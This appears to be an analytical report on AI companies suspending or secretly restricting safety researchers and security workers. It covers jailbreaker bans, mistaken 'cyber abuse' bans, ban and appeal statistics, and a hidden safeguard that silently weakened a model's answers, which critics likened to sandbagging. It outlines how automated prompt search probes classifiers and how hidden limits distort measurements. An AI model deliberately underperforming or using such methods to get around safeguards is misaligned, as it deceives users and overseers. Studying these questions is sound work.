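OpenAI's usage policy still contains the rule it cited in 2024, along with the broader ban on unsolicited safety testing. A researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract hidden reasoning without permission therefore risks at least a warning. Simply asking the model how it reached its answer is a less clear case, and the outcome depends on what OpenAI counts as circumvention.

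### Is a jailbreaker a safety researcher?

Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who noticed X's new ban on jailbreaking, announced on X in 2025 that OpenAI had banned Pliny's account. OpenAI later reinstated it. The case drew attention because Pliny is probably the best-known person to break models' safeguards in public, and because observers disagree about whether such jailbreaking counts as research.

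The activity qualifies under Longpre and colleagues' definition. Public jailbreaks also give everyone evidence about how well a new model's safeguards work, and the developer can read the posts and fix the weakness. Longpre and colleagues found that cautious researchers sometimes shared results only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce and delayed public awareness of serious flaws.

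The objection is that Pliny publishes working jailbreaks that anyone can copy, often soon after a model comes out. Longpre and colleagues' definition also requires researchers to use their findings mainly to promote safety. The group expects them to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Someone who posts a working prompt the same day does not meet that standard, even if their motive is sincere.

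Someone can think that Pliny's work improves safety and also that a company may reasonably suspend the account. The disagreement is mostly about publication, but a classifier detects only the attack, so it would flag a jailbreak by Pliny and the same jailbreak by a graduate student who plans to tell the company first. The reinstatement doesn't resolve this disagreement, since a company can restore an account without approving of what its owner does.

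### The "cyber abuse" notices of 2026

Many complaints in 2026 concerned "cyber abuse", OpenAI's label for suspected hacking. In July, OpenAI flagged the account of Matthew Berman, who makes YouTube videos about AI, for cyber abuse, though the flag does not show that he had misused a model.

The same label appears in what may be the clearest recent case of a safety researcher losing access. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, a doctoral student who studies language models' security and their tendency to flatter users reports that the company withdrew its warning but left the account locked.

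The case that attracted the most coverage involved a security researcher, known on X as log4j, who had used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to reverse-engineer the software of a 2025 Samsung television. On October 23, log4j reported that OpenAI had banned the account for cyber abuse and that about $500 in credit was lost with it. According to log4j, the work involved only log4j's own devices and did not aim to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

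Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, an article for 404 Media, links similar complaints from other users to a tool of the same name, which had made it easy to use an AI agent to replace the manufacturer's software on a household device. People had used it to remove advertising from televisions and revive gadgets that their makers had abandoned. According to VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), a Chinese-speaking user reported on October 12 that they had lost a four-year-old account after trying the tool with Codex. On November 2, a developer reported receiving a cyber abuse warning after a security review of their own code.

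OpenAI's first public response came on October 26, after the open-source programmer Eric S. Raymond had attacked the AI companies' safety policies. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental". He blamed "difficult decision boundaries", said that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and promised a fix.

The ban lasted eleven days. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, describes an email from OpenAI that log4j posted on November 3. OpenAI apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored access. The email mentions neither reverse engineering nor a change of policy, though the article treats it as official approval for all non-malicious reverse engineering.

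This is unusually good evidence for a false positive because the user described the work in public before the ban, an OpenAI engineer publicly explained the likely error, and the company admitted a mistake by email. The email is weaker evidence, since it is public only as log4j's screenshot. As late as November 10, VPNLab wrote that OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had affected or whether banned users would get them back. Both reports can be true if OpenAI was handling accounts one at a time.

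In this case, OpenAI closed an entire account and took eleven days to correct the mistake, although its API rules for suspected hacking seem to provide for seven-day suspensions.

Such cases are easy to overcount. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained at the same time, but in the reports VPNLab collected, Claude had refused to reverse-engineer programs and Anthropic had not banned anyone for asking. Koebler also mentions that Decomp.wtf, a project that helped people reverse-engineer games, had shut down. According to VPNLab, its author closed it after other hobbyists objected, without pressure from any AI company.

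### Other security workers and ordinary customers

Five researchers lost access in August 2026 to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, which gives users OpenAI has vetted a model with fewer restrictions. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch, quotes OpenAI telling one of them that "this was an issue on our end". OpenAI attributed the loss to a technical error, which would mean that no classifier or reviewer had judged the researchers' work.

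The security worker chasepd reports in *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem* that Anthropic's ban covered the Claude app, the API and chasepd's phone number. chasepd lists the likely causes as code review, threat modeling (working out how someone might attack a system), bug bounty work and practice on a legal hacking site. These causes are plausible, but chasepd inferred them without an explanation from Anthropic.

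Many people who lose access have no connection to research or security. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended an agricultural technology company's entire organization of about 70 users without warning even its administrators. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an employee, recalls searching through recent activity for a cause because the email read like a notice to one person. Colleagues realized that everyone had received the email only when they compared notes.

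In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* (hugodaniel), a software developer tells a similar story and attributes the ban to an attempt to generate a file of standing instructions for Claude. Anthropic sent a refund notice but no explanation. On November 7, 2026, OpenAI customers reported a wave of closures affecting shared team accounts, free API accounts and $200-a-month subscriptions, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes those reports as unverified.

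If AI companies sometimes close the accounts of farm technology firms by mistake, they will sometimes close a safety researcher's account for reasons unrelated to safety research. OpenAI may also deactivate an account if its owner hasn't completed an identity or age check. A researcher who loses access the day after a jailbreak experiment will naturally suspect the experiment, but the cause may be something else.

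### How many cases are confirmed?

The table groups the main cases by type of work. It uses Longpre and colleagues' broad definition of AI safety research, so it includes Southen and Boucher.

| Kind of work | Who | Company's action | Best evidence | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Unnamed researchers at four companies | Suspensions | Joint statement by 23 authors, without details | None reported |
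| AI safety research | Reid Southen | Three or four Midjourney bans | Detailed first-hand account with published test results | No reason given |
| AI safety research | Tim Boucher | Midjourney ban | First-hand account; journalists repeated the test | No reply |
| AI safety research | Marco Figueroa | OpenAI warning | Own post; other users reported the same email | Explained why it hides reasoning |
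| AI safety research | Doctoral student | OpenAI suspension | Own post, which quotes an OpenAI email | Error admitted, according to the student |
| Disputed | Pliny | OpenAI ban | Own posts | Account reinstated |
| Security work | log4j | OpenAI ban | Own posts and a screenshot of OpenAI's email | Error admitted, account restored |
| Security work | Five members of Trusted Access for Cyber | Access revoked | TechCrunch's reporting | Technical error admitted |
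| Security work | chasepd | Anthropic ban | Own post | No explanation reported |
| Ordinary use | Agricultural technology company | Anthropic suspended about 70 users | One employee's post | No reply at the time of the post |
| Ordinary use | hugodaniel | Anthropic ban | Own post | Refund without explanation |

No company in the first group of cases has publicly confirmed that it suspended someone over safety research. The doctoral student's case comes closest, since it includes a quoted email in which OpenAI withdraws a warning. The best-supported false positives are in security work, where OpenAI admitted to log4j and to a member of its trusted access program that it had made errors.

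Even fewer cases count if AI safety research means only work on dangerous capabilities, attacks against safeguards or a model's tendency to mislead. That definition excludes Southen's copyright tests and, arguably, Boucher's nude images. The unnamed researchers may or may not qualify. That leaves Figueroa, who received a warning, and the student, whose report nobody has independently checked. Pliny also counts if public jailbreaking is accepted as research.

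Suspensions of safety researchers may be rare, which would be consistent with the lax enforcement of 2024. But few would be publicly known even if they were common. Longpre and colleagues kept most of their cases anonymous, and researchers who hope to recover an account or work with the company later have good reason to stay quiet. Some of the most intensive testing also takes place with the developer's consent, as when OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio. Those testers run little risk of a mistaken ban, so their experience is almost no evidence of what happens to outsiders who send the same prompts from ordinary accounts.

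## Can a company restrict research without telling the researcher?

The people in the cases above found out that they had lost access, but a company can also leave an account open and weaken the model's answers on certain subjects without notice. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden restriction of this kind and stopped hiding it about a day later.

### What Anthropic released on June 9, 2026

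Fable 5 was the first publicly available model in Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that users would get a notice each time.

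A fourth area, "frontier LLM development" (building the most advanced language models), appeared only in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety document for the new models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and AI chip design. Under the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced, Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

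Anthropic named three methods as examples:

- **Changing the prompt.** Software adds to or rewrites the request before the model reads it. It could insert an instruction to keep the answer general, for instance.
- **Steering vectors.** As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers can find a pattern in those numbers that goes with a certain behavior, then strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model runs. The request stays the same, but the answer changes.
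- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning.** The company trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone. It can apply the change only to flagged requests, so the user gets a slightly different model under the same name.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000 if "traffic" means requests, and expected these to come mainly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The safeguard could therefore affect a large share of one lab's work. If those organizations used Claude as much as the average customer, they would send at most 0.1% of all traffic, and Claude would give weakened answers to roughly 30% of their requests or more. If they used it ten times as much, the figure would be about 3%.

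### Why restrict this work, and why in secret?

In the system card, Anthropic gave a safety reason for the restriction. It feared speeding up other developers whose models might carry similar risks without similar safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also hold back companies that ignore the terms. A spokesperson later added a national security reason. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to get more out of their own chips.

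Anthropic explained the secrecy only when it apologized. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

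Restricting research without telling the researcher can let a company block fewer harmless requests. Notices help an attacker search for a wording that gets through. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on AI safety, points to a method from the UK AI Security Institute that automates this search by improving prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. A company that expects such attacks has to block more requests close to the forbidden topic, including more harmless ones. An attacker who sees only a slightly worse answer has much less information to guide the search.

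Anthropic had real reason to worry about people defeating its safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls and Fable 5 returned around July 1 with a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. These events do not show, however, that visible notices had helped the attackers.

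The argument would also apply, at least as strongly, to biological weapons and hacking, where Anthropic chose to notify users, and the essay's author could not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that Anthropic had more experience in those areas. It had already run classifiers on earlier models and described the visible ones on Fable 5 as an extension of that work, whereas frontier development was a new area. If so, the main benefit of secrecy was an earlier launch.

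### The objections and the reversal

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding everyone else back, so AI would still advance and power would become more concentrated. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who thought the policy supported the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

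Others accepted the restriction but objected to the secrecy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable 5 to develop frontier models, but that hiding the intervention was a serious mistake. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned".

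Lambert's phrase refers to sandbagging, a central worry in AI safety that a model might appear to help while deliberately doing worse than it could. In its system card, Anthropic discusses the danger that a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers. With the hidden safeguard, the company would have deliberately caused a limited form of the same behavior. The decision would have been the company's rather than the model's, but a user who sees only the answers cannot tell the difference.

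A more practical objection concerned mistakes. The essay predicted that the classifier would flag harmless work, as Anthropic's earlier classifiers had, and pointed out that users cannot report an error they never see. Visible filters are easier to correct. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reported that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got a notice that the model had been downgraded. By the time the article appeared, the same question produced a normal answer. If Fable 5 had given a vague answer without a notice, the writer might have concluded that it was bad at biology.

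Anthropic reversed its policy on Wednesday, June 10, announcing that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 from that week on. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so researchers whose work resembled what the classifiers flag would see each restriction but could expect more of them.

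Lambert praised the quick reversal but felt it did not fully repair the broken trust, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions altogether.

### How the safeguard works now

The restriction still exists. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, it applies to "a narrow set" of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and kernels (small programs that run calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. The last example fits the national security reason. Pretraining pipelines, which Anthropic named in June, are no longer among the examples. But the list isn't exhaustive, so a researcher can't assume that Anthropic now allows work on them.

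In the Claude apps, users see a notice when the model has switched and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers check everything Claude reads, including files and search results. A researcher who uploads a paper on distributed training could therefore trigger a switch even if they only ask about its grammar.

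On the API, by contrast, Anthropic refuses the request by default and returns a category, in this case "frontier_llm". Developers can choose to have another model retry it automatically. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour after a retry. The responses to these requests don't indicate a new refusal, but each still names the model that produced it. Anyone running an experiment with automatic retries therefore needs to record the model's name with every answer.

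To discourage large-scale attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for these refusals even if Claude has written nothing. It justifies the charge by saying that false positives are least common in the categories it bills, but it gives no figures there and acknowledges that benign machine learning work can trigger a refusal. A researcher whose harmless request is refused this way is therefore still charged. Anthropic's help article doesn't explain whether a switch also counts toward the account-wide thresholds that can lead to a warning.

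Similar classifiers now cover some of Anthropic's other models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a visible switch from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, which has no such restriction. It is less clear what applies to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's November 9 announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), mentions strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. In late November, the developer guide did not yet list Fable 5.2 among the models it covered.

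Anthropic wrote in its apology that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place", but the change it announced covered only frontier development. When a classifier flags a request for another reason, Anthropic may also add instructions that steer Claude's answer. It is unclear from the apology whether users would learn of this.

### Which safety research could the classifier catch?

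Safety research overlaps with building frontier models when researchers train models or work on their internals. The essay on silent safeguards gives three examples: safety pretraining, which tries to make a model safer from the first stage of training; safety post-training, which adjusts its behavior afterward; and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model. A study that only sends prompts to a finished model, such as a test of refusals in rare languages, has little to do with building frontier models.

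Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a model becomes more honest if its training data contains fewer stories about successful liars. The student trains two small models, one on the full data and one on filtered data, and asks Claude to fix the code that divides the work among eight processors. A company building a rival to Claude could need help with the same code. The number of processors might indicate that the student's project is small, but only if that number is in the classifier's input.

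Anthropic says its classifiers narrowly target frontier development and should leave the vast majority of AI research alone. That may well be true, but most AI research isn't about how to train large models, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how often the classifiers affect safety projects that are.

No report from June identifies a safety project that received secretly weakened answers. The essay's author and several friends in the field could not tell whether the safeguard would affect their research, and were "extremely hesitant" to use Fable 5. Their hesitation is evidence that they lost trust, but it doesn't show that any experiments were damaged. The best first-hand report is a reader's comment on the essay, posted after the reversal. Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 while the reader was checking, and trying to fix, possibly faulty mathematics in a machine learning paper. The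 reader doesn't describe the work as safety research or name the classifier responsible, but says the answers were good enough that, without the notice, the reader would have missed the switch.

This comment also shows why the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none occurred. A researcher whose answers got slightly worse would have had nothing to report. But the secrecy was so brief that it probably affected few projects, if any.

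A different safeguard is more likely to interfere with misalignment experiments. Researchers often ask a model to write its reasoning in a scratchpad before it answers, to look for signs of deception. Anthropic's developer guide lists such scratchpads among the common causes of a "reasoning_extraction" refusal and recommends no substitute model for these refusals. A refusal can block an experiment outright, but the researcher learns the reason and can redesign the prompt, for example by using the summaries of Claude's reasoning that Anthropic provides.

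### How a hidden limit corrupts a measurement

Suppose a researcher compares a new model with an older one on 200 tasks that involve repairing the code of safety experiments. Without any restriction, the new model would solve 80% of the tasks and the older one 60%. But a classifier flags 50 of the tasks, and a hidden limit cuts the new model's success rate on those to 40%. The new model then solves 120 of the 150 unflagged tasks and 20 of the flagged ones, for a score of 70%. The researcher measures a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

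The table compares this with what the researcher would find if the company acted openly. It assumes that the older model does equally well on flagged and unflagged tasks.

| What happens to the new model | Tasks the researcher can use | Its score | Older model's score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 200 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Hidden limit on 50 tasks | 200, as far as the researcher knows | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
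| Visible switch on 50 tasks | 150, after dropping the labeled answers | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Suspension halfway through | 100 | 80% | 60% | 20 points, with more uncertainty |

The measured gap equals the true gap minus *f* × *d*, where *f* is the share of tasks the company limits and *d* is the drop in the success rate on those tasks. Here that is 20 − (0.25 × 40) = 10 points. The researcher sees only the 10-point gap and cannot tell what produced it. The result would be the same if the company had limited half the tasks and cut the success rate on them by 20 points, or if it had limited none and the new model were only 10 points better.

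A larger test doesn't solve the problem. With 200 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error around the measured gap is about 9 points either way. With 2,000 tasks, it falls to about 3 points, but the estimate stays centered on 10 points, so the researcher becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

A visible switch still limits a study. If the flagged tasks are the ones that matter most, the researcher loses them and can draw conclusions only about the rest. But the researcher can report this limit in the paper, and readers can judge how much it matters.

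The error could be worse in a study of sandbagging. Suppose a team gives a model the same 100 coding tasks twice, first as university homework and then as part of a rival company's training project. The model solves 80 the first time and 55 the second. The team might conclude that the model had decided to sabotage its developer's competitors. If a classifier had instead recognized the second description and triggered a hidden limit, the scores would be correct, but the team would have mistaken the developer's policy for the model's decision.

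### Is this worse than a suspension?

A suspension usually does more immediate damage to the researcher than a hidden limit does, because it can stop a whole team's work. With a hidden limit, the work can continue and the answers may still be useful. If the researcher only wants help with some code, a slightly worse answer is the lesser harm.

A hidden limit damages research results more than a suspension does. A suspended researcher knows where the data ends, keeps the results collected before that point, and can appeal or move to another model. A researcher who doesn't know that the model's answers have been made worse has no reason to appeal or switch, and may publish results based on those answers. Other people may then rely on them, including people who have never used the restricted model.

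Once a company has announced that it sometimes weakens answers in secret, even researchers whose requests it never touched have to consider, when they get a poor result on a related task, whether the model failed or the company intervened. They could test for this by sending the same task in different disguises and comparing the answers. Another commenter on the essay expected Chinese developers to do this and learn to recognize weakened answers within hours, although someone else doubted that it would be so easy for people who had never seen the unrestricted model. A large company can afford such tests more easily than a doctoral student can, so secrecy may be least effective against the competitors it was meant to slow down.

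## How often is the wrong account suspended?

No AI company is known to publish an error rate for its suspensions. Anthropic comes closest, publishing every six months the number of accounts it has banned, appeals it has received and bans it has overturned. Those totals have risen steeply, but they give almost no indication of what share of bans are wrongful and include nothing specific to safety researchers.

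### Anthropic's half-yearly totals

Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024. Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the total for the second half of 2025. The last three columns of the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals and are approximate, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the appeals in one period concern bans from the same period.

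| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals won | Bans overturned per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

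The number of appeals per 100 bans barely changed in 2026. It should have dropped if the ten million extra bans had fallen mostly on fake accounts whose operators never appeal. This is only weak evidence that real people lost accounts, because someone who can automate registrations can also automate appeals.

The share of appeals won rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become better at recognizing mistaken bans.

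### Why neither percentage is an error rate

The low success rate of appeals doesn't show how many suspensions were mistaken. A failure rate of about 90% could mean that 90% of the people who appealed had broken the rules, or that most were innocent and reviewers rejected their appeals unread. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, therefore goes beyond its figures when it concludes that appeals are almost useless and that Anthropic would rather punish ten thousand innocent users than let one guilty user go.

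The bigger gap is the 96 or 97 bans in every 100 that nobody appealed. A fraudster with spare accounts has little reason to contest a ban, but so does an occasional user who can switch to another company's chatbot. The number of people who appealed may also be smaller than the number of appeals. 新智元 mentions one user who appealed three times, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts repeated attempts.

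Estimates of how many bans were mistaken vary widely with what is assumed about the majority who didn't appeal. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, Anthropic was wrong in 0.37% of cases. If it was wrong about people who didn't appeal as often as its reviewers found it wrong about those who did, it made about 1.2 million mistakes. If reviewers also rejected half of the valid appeals, the number doubles to 2.4 million. Even the lowest estimate isn't a firm minimum, because companies can restore accounts that they had good reason to ban.

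The error rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic's totals include bans for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported region. Banning a doctoral student who connects from an unsupported region correctly enforces the rule, but it doesn't prevent any misuse.

The totals also don't show how many people were banned, because one operator can hold many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that replace each banned account with a new one, including a network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Suppose a company bans 20,000 accounts belonging to one such network and mistakenly bans 100 honest individuals with one account each. Only about 0.5% of its bans are wrong, but 100 of the 101 parties it banned are innocent.

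### What caused the jump in 2026?

Anthropic did not explain why the number of bans it reported rose from 1.45 million to 11.4 million between the last two periods. It described the bans the same way for both periods, so a change in wording cannot explain the jump. The description did change before these two periods, so earlier totals may not be comparable with later ones. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy alone. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also mentioned the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

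The campaigns to copy Claude that Anthropic has disclosed account for very few of its account bans. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. According to ICTbusiness' *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Gaining Illicit Access to Claude*, Anthropic later accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more. Even if Anthropic banned all these accounts in the first half of 2026, they would make up about 0.4% of its bans in that period.

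Anthropic says that in August and September it expanded its systems for detecting violations. This was after the period with the 11.4 million bans, so the next total could be higher still. The statement is in the document that Anthropic filed in October for its planned share sale, which is summarized in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic also estimates that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so at least some of the accounts it acted against belonged to paying customers.

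新智元 suggests mass-produced fake accounts and location checks as causes of the increase. That would fit its report of a user whose account Anthropic closed 15 minutes after registration. The user had not yet sent a message, so the content of a conversation can't have triggered the ban. Bulk registration plausibly explains most of the increase, but Anthropic has not released the breakdown by reason that would confirm it.

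### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, along with government requests for user data. It has no worldwide total of bans or appeals.

OpenAI reports some enforcement data under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online services, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read that data. OpenAI sorts its actions by type of violation, detection method and restriction applied, but not by what the user was trying to do. It includes warnings under "suspension", so the suspension total overstates how many people lost access. The report covers ChatGPT and several related services in the EU, but not the API.

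OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", but it gives no error rate for bans. According to OpenAI, trained staff typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to a closed account, while an automated system tracked them and could close repeat offenders' accounts. This suggests that a person usually looked at each violation but not necessarily at the decision to ban.

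More data on wrongful suspensions may follow. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to fall under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

Google is not known to publish a count of banned Gemini accounts. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers services that were subject to the DSA's strictest rules in August 2025, when no generative AI service was subject to them yet.

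AI companies could publish a more detailed breakdown of their bans. X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* divides about 4.2 million account suspensions on the social network by policy area and by whether software or a person suspended the account. In one policy area, software carried out 97% of roughly 1.8 million suspensions. A similar table from an AI company would at least separate bans for dangerous content from bans for fake accounts.

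### Faults that have nothing to do with the user

Some wrongful suspensions don't involve a judgment about the user. In June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended." *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a record from the outage-tracking site Pulsetic, dates the incident to June 5 and gives its length as 2 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed their owners, but did not publish the cause or the number of people affected.

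In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) complains that people who appealed before the fix stayed locked out because support staff could not reopen a final decision. An OpenAI representative replied that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialized team had reviewed it manually. If so, Madbaron's case is not evidence about the fault. However, the support email Madbaron quotes leaves open the possibility that some appeals were "reviewed before a broader fix was in place", so others may have had this problem.

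Three weeks later, OpenAI had another fault that is easy to confuse with the first. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) describes lost subscriptions and mentions no suspensions. In a forum post, *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a paying customer reports losing an account on June 25, the day that fault appeared, and believes many others did too. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the shared date alone doesn't show that the two events are connected.

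A bug in a billing or login system can affect any user, whatever they ask the model, and it tends to affect many people at once, so the company notices and can restore everyone together. A classifier's mistakes fall mainly on people whose requests resemble misuse, and they happen one at a time. A researcher who loses an account this way may be the only person who knows that anything went wrong. OpenAI didn't publish the cause of the June 5 fault. The quick mass repair looks more like the response to a technical failure, though a faulty classifier update remains possible.

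### How a tiny error rate can hide a large risk

A hypothetical company has 10 million accounts. Attackers hold 1,000 of them and safety researchers hold 5,000. The company's monitor flags 90% of the attackers' accounts, 30% of the researchers' and 0.01% of the rest.

| Group | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged | Share of all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 26% |
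| Safety researchers | 5,000 | 30% | 1,500 | 44% |
| Everyone else | 9,994,000 | 0.01% | about 1,000 | 29% |

About three quarters of the roughly 3,400 accounts this monitor flags are legitimate, even though it classifies 99.97% of accounts correctly and wrongly flags only one legitimate account in 4,000. This happens because legitimate users outnumber attackers by about 10,000 to one. It is an example of the base-rate problem, in which even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare.

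The risk is also uneven. An ordinary user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flagged, while a safety researcher has a 3 in 10 chance, which is 3,000 times as high. The company could truthfully advertise its average error rate of 1 in 4,000, but a researcher could learn almost nothing from it about their own risk.

The 30% figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. No company has published the real number. If the monitor flagged only 1% of researchers, they would make up less than 3% of flagged accounts, though their risk of being flagged would still be 100 times an ordinary user's. But 30% is plausible for people who test models regularly. If each day of testing carried a separate 0.36% chance of a flag, about 30% of researchers would have received at least one after 100 days.

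Human review reduces the number of mistaken bans, but it may help researchers least. Suppose a company flags 900 attackers, 1,500 researchers and 1,000 other users. Reviewers uphold every flag on an attacker and clear 90% of the other users, but they clear only half of the researchers, whose prompts are harder to tell from an attacker's. The company then bans 900 attackers, 750 researchers and 100 other users. Researchers were 44% of the flagged accounts, and after review they still make up 43% of the bans.

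Suppose the same company also bans a million fake accounts for bulk registration. The 750 researchers would then account for less than 0.1% of all bans. Even if all of them appealed and won, the company would report fewer than one overturned ban per 1,000, a lower rate than Anthropic's in any of the four periods. Nobody could tell from that report that the company had banned 15% of the safety researchers among its users.

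### Which figures would settle the question?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not known to publish suspension counts broken down by research purpose, and they may not record suspensions that way. A company usually doesn't know that an account belongs to a safety researcher unless the researcher has told it.

An audit could still estimate the overall error rate. The company would draw 1,000 bans at random, including ones that nobody appealed, and have independent reviewers examine the evidence for each. If the reviewers found 30 mistakes, the error rate would be about 3%, give or take one percentage point. Applied to 11.4 million bans, that would mean between 220,000 and 460,000 mistakes, a much narrower range than Anthropic's appeal figures allow.

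Such an audit would probably miss the researchers, because a random sample of 1,000 bans in the example above would contain fewer than one researcher on average. To measure their risk, a company would have to start from accounts it knows belong to safety researchers, such as those of applicants to its research programs. It could then report how many of those accounts it flagged, suspended and restored in a year, and why. The result might still understate the risk to researchers in general, because reviewers can more easily recognize researchers the company already knows.

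Researchers could also collect part of this evidence without the companies' help. Public complaints come from people who lost an account, so they don't show how many others ran similar tests without trouble. If 100 labs agreed in advance to report each year whether they had lost access, the reports would count both groups. If none of the 100 lost access in a year, the annual risk for similar labs would very probably be below 3%.

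## What can a suspended researcher do?

A suspended researcher can appeal to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both have an appeals procedure, but neither guarantees an answer by a certain date. Some people have regained access after complaining in public. European law adds rights, but they fit chatbots poorly and may not cover the API, where most large experiments run.

### Where to file an appeal

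OpenAI has separate appeal routes for warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. If users receive a suspension notice and another notice, it tells them to use the link in the notice they want to contest.

| Company's action | Where to appeal | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI warning | Link in the warning email | Appeal intake form |
| OpenAI temporary suspension | Link in the suspension email | None listed |
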